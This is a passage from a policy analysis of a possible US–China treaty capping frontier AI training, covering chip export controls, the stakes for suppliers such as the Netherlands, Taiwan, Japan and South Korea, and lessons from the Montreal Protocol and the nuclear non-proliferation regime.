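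| China | Its chance to overtake the United States | An end to chip controls, an equal say in enforcement | It has none |
| Netherlands | Some of ASML's sales | Compensation, help against Chinese retaliation | For a time, with EU support |
| Taiwan | TSMC's AI orders, some strategic importance | Security guarantees, a say in the rules | Hardly, since it relies on American arms |
| Japan | Sales of chipmaking tools and materials | Compensation, help against Chinese retaliation | With difficulty, since it relies on American defence |
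| South Korea | Memory sales, its own AI plans | Compensation, access to supervised compute | With difficulty, for the same reason |

The United States and China both consider AI critical to their economic and military strength, according to AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). How much each would lose under a treaty depends on the kind of limit. The United States has about seven times as much compute on its soil as China. A low ceiling on training runs would waste much of that advantage, because China can already reach the ceiling easily. A freeze on the number of chips would preserve the advantage indefinitely. The Americans therefore have reason to prefer a freeze and the Chinese a ceiling, and a treaty with both would require a concession from each.

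China also supplies rare earths and other critical minerals that other countries need. It had suspended its export controls on them until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and the dispute over rare earths was still open after the Shenzhen summit. If the United States threatened to withhold chips, China could threaten to withhold minerals from the United States and its allies.

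The Dutch government has already faced this kind of pressure. In autumn 2025 it issued an order to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories in response. European carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch suspended the order within weeks. A limit on AI would probably cost the Netherlands less in lost sales than a dispute like that, because ASML's customers also make chips for phones and computers.

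South Korea would probably lose the most relative to the size of its economy, because SK Hynix and Samsung sell so much memory for AI chips. Both companies run large memory factories in China, so either large government could punish them. Japan's toolmakers and chemical companies would be less exposed because they sell to every kind of chipmaker.

Taiwan has a security problem that money can't solve. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on TSMC gives other countries a reason to defend the island. Halting AI chip production would weaken that reason somewhat. Under the draft treaty, both founders would also have to consent to every sale of chipmaking machines, so TSMC could not buy a lithography machine without permission from Beijing, which claims Taiwan as its territory. Letting Taiwan follow the rules without signing, as Scher and colleagues suggest, would not remove Beijing's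 veto. Taiwan could hardly defy the United States, but its government might reasonably suspect that the Americans were trading away its security.

The other three would find a joint request from the United States and China much harder to refuse than an American one. A Japanese minister now risks Chinese retaliation for tightening controls and an American response for loosening them. If both governments wanted the same controls, only refusal would be risky. Whether the smaller suppliers are willing therefore matters most for a coalition without China, such as the one Belfield proposes.

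### Controls built to keep one side ahead

The United States developed its hold on the chip supply to stay ahead of China. A joint limit would use many of the same mechanisms to restrain both countries, and China would have to trust those mechanisms.

The January 2026 rule on the H200 shows the difference between the two purposes. The stated aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) is to maintain American technological superiority. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The presumption of denial remains for faster chips and for Chinese companies' sites in other countries.

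To get a case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them
- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received
- the buyer will screen customers who use the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before export

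These conditions protect American supply and keep certain users out, but they don't cap the size of a buyer's training runs. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could get up to 500,000. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so 500,000 of them running at 40% of their rated speed could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a month. A government that only wants to stay ahead might accept that because its own companies would have more and better chips, but a coalition trying to keep everyone under a ceiling could not.

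Some people see the existing controls as useful leverage. China wants better chips, and the United States can offer them, under supervision, in exchange for restraint. Without the controls it would have less to offer. The way the talks are organized suits such a bargain. According to a commentary from Fudan University, trade negotiators now coordinate the talks, which will probably lean towards export controls and the governance of models.

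The opposing argument is that the controls convince China that any American proposal is another attempt to hold it back. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that the United States wanted talks because it feared losing the race. They expected more restrictions, which they thought would only speed up China's efforts to supply itself. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad.

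Both arguments can be right. Suppose relief from the controls is worth *r* to China, China thinks the United States will deliver it with probability *q*, and China loses *c* by accepting the limit. China gains from the deal only if *q* × *r* is greater than *c*. Tighter controls raise *r*, because there is more to lift, but they may lower *q*. If *c* is 0.5, *r* is 1 and *q* is 0.6, the expected relief is worth 0.6 and China accepts. If new controls raise *r* to 1.5 and cut *q* to 0.5, the expected relief rises to 0.75 and the deal becomes more attractive. If they cut *q* to 0.3 instead, it falls to 0.45 and China refuses.

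There is some evidence that *r* is smaller than American officials assume. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chip industry. They may still want Nvidia's best chips, which they can't legally buy. But *r* will fall further as Huawei improves, so if the United States wants to trade its controls for a limit, it has a reason to do so soon.

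China might trust the arrangement more if it controlled part of it. Its draft controls on AI exports would give it a licensing system, and its police could close the market in smuggled chips far more easily than American customs officers can. Under the draft treaty, the two founders would share control over supplies to everyone else. This would require the United States to give up its sole control, which it has shown no sign of wanting to do.

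### How steady American policy has been

A promise of relief is worth less if the government making it often changes its policy. The United States made at least five large changes to its AI chip rules in under two years. It adopted a worldwide licensing system in January 2025 and abandoned it in May. In 2026, it began case-by-case review for the H200 in January, stopped requiring individual licences for much of the Emirates' trade in July, and restricted remote access in November.

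Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) called this record "inconsistent and mercurial" in April, before the last two changes. Companies and governments in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have to plan around American rules but couldn't tell whether those rules would tighten or loosen. The administration had eased sales of the H200 and put a 25% tariff on them, while Congress was working on bills to tighten controls.

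Chatham House also argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because smugglers get around the controls, better algorithms let developers get more out of each chip, and success depends increasingly on how widely a country uses AI. It would add other controls, such as compute thresholds, limits on who can query a model and at what scale, and checks on cloud customers.

The point about algorithms is the most serious for a limit on training, because better algorithms let the same chips do more every year. The point about widespread use matters for economic competition but not much for a limit, because a country can put small models in every office without exceeding it. Chatham House's main example, DeepSeek, is weaker than it looks, because although the company did a great deal with modest hardware, it still relied on Nvidia's chips.

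One reply to the charge of inconsistency is that controls have to change as the technology improves. Nvidia's B200 scores more than twice as high as the H200 on the American measure, so a threshold that was near the frontier a few years ago now blocks chips well behind it. Raising the threshold as better chips appear can keep the gap between the two countries roughly constant while American companies earn money from older products. This is a reasonable defence of the January rule, but it doesn't explain why the United States adopted a worldwide system and dropped it four months later.

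It also works only if the goal is to stay ahead. An old chip is just as useful for breaking a fixed ceiling after Nvidia releases a better one, and more efficient training makes it more useful. A coalition enforcing a ceiling would therefore have to tighten its controls over time, while a government that only wants to stay ahead can loosen them.

A treaty might be steadier than the export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the January rule into effect the day it published it, and American law let it do so without advance notice or public comment. Leaving a treaty would be more visible and take longer, because the draft by Scher and colleagues requires a year's notice. But Chinese negotiators would still have to consider what the next American president might do.

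### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an encouraging precedent for starting small. Two dozen countries signed it to cut the production of chlorofluorocarbons, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett attributes much of this to the treaty's trade restrictions. Members had to ban trade with non-members in CFCs and some products containing them. The bans kept production from moving to non-members and made membership more attractive as the group grew. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country risked joining a group too small to matter. Richer members later paid poorer ones for the extra costs of complying.

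A simplified version of the argument shows how large a coalition has to be. Suppose a country's trade in the restricted goods is worth *T*, a share *m* of that trade is with members, and complying has a net cost *c*. If the country joins, it keeps its trade with members and loses the rest. If it stays out, it loses its trade with members and keeps the rest. It does better by joining when *m* is greater than ½(1 + *c*/*T*).

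| Cost of complying, compared with the trade at stake | Share of trade the members must have |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 55% |
| 60% | more than 80% |
| 100% or more | no share is enough |

Phasing out CFCs cost little because chemical companies found substitutes. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. The trade measures were therefore needed only to persuade reluctant governments. South Korea joined in 1992, partly to protect its exports, and Taiwan follows the rules although it can't join.

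AI is like CFCs in that a few producers make a good that others need to import. But a government that expects superintelligence to decide who dominates the world would value it far more than its chip trade, so no trade ban would persuade that government to give it up. The United States also has less reason to act first than it had with CFCs, because pausing AI alone would gain it little time, while cutting CFCs would have helped Americans whatever other countries did.

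A holdout also did less damage under the Montreal Protocol than an AI holdout would. Ozone depends on total emissions, so a small country that stayed out made the problem only slightly worse. Large-scale cheating was hard to hide because CFCs build up in the air, whereas a secret training run leaves no comparable trace there. In 2018 scientists noticed unexpected emissions of one CFC, and the following year they traced a large part to eastern China.

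### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the better precedent for cooperation between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it during the Cold War, and it opened for signature in 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and accepted inspections. In return, they could receive civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognized nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

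The Nuclear Suppliers Group came later, after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven exporting countries, including both superpowers, began meeting in London the next year to agree on common rules. The group's members did not make full inspections a general condition of supply until 1992. China joined in 2004, and the group now has 48 members.

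The Soviet Union helped write the nuclear rules from the start, whereas China has been the main target of the chip controls. The nuclear case therefore supports bringing China into a supplier agreement early, although Belfield has good reasons to doubt that China would join.

The nuclear record also suggests how smaller partners would behave. In the 1970s both South Korea and Taiwan worked towards nuclear weapons, and both gave in to American pressure. They depended on the United States for protection, as they do now. But the United States had to want the result enough to threaten its allies, and it has not yet threatened them over any limit on AI.

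The superpowers could agree on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it restrained other countries and let the superpowers keep their own weapons. A limit on frontier AI would require the two leading countries to stop first. They might find it easier to agree on a similar treaty for AI, in which both continued development and kept others from catching up. That would reduce the number of holdouts, but the developers most likely to build a dangerous model would continue.

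The two superpowers did later limit their own arsenals, beginning in 1972. Each still had enough weapons to deter an attack, so a small amount of cheating would not have been decisive. A government that thinks that whoever builds superintelligence first will win everything could not tolerate even a small amount of cheating.

The nuclear treaty has also lasted despite four holdouts. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four have nuclear weapons. The suppliers made an exception for India in 2008, at American urging. If one dangerous AI model could harm everyone, a limit would not work with four holdouts or an exception for a friendly country.

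### What would show willingness

Governments can hold talks and make broad statements while continuing to race. Better evidence would be an action that a government intending to race would be reluctant to take.

| Act | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stopping a domestic developer's training run because it exceeds a stated limit | The United States has a voluntary scheme for early access to finished models and rejected licensing |
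| Defining "minimum guardrails" with a number or a banned kind of system | The presidents did not discuss a definition |
| Reporting one of its own incidents through the channel | Staffing and thresholds were not public in mid-November |
| Admitting the other country's inspectors to a large data centre | The published plans cover only exchanges of information and methods |
| Applying chip rules to every large training run, whatever the customer's nationality | The November rule on rented chips covers customers from China and other embargoed countries |
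| Closing the Chinese market in smuggled chips | Selling them inside China is legal |

The first act would be the most convincing, because the government would give up part of its lead. Inspections would reveal secrets, but the two countries could begin with a single site each and stop if it went badly. If China closed the smuggling market, its motive would be unclear, since it might be protecting Huawei from competition.

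The smaller suppliers, the Netherlands and Japan, could also show willingness by offering to license machines for Chinese factories that accepted inspections and a limit, instead of only deciding which machines China may not have. The offer would give China something to gain from a limit, though neither government could do much without American agreement.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs will probably take up much of the meeting. If the two discuss AI again and define "minimum" in a way that would force either country to cancel a planned training run, that would be the first official support for a joint limit.
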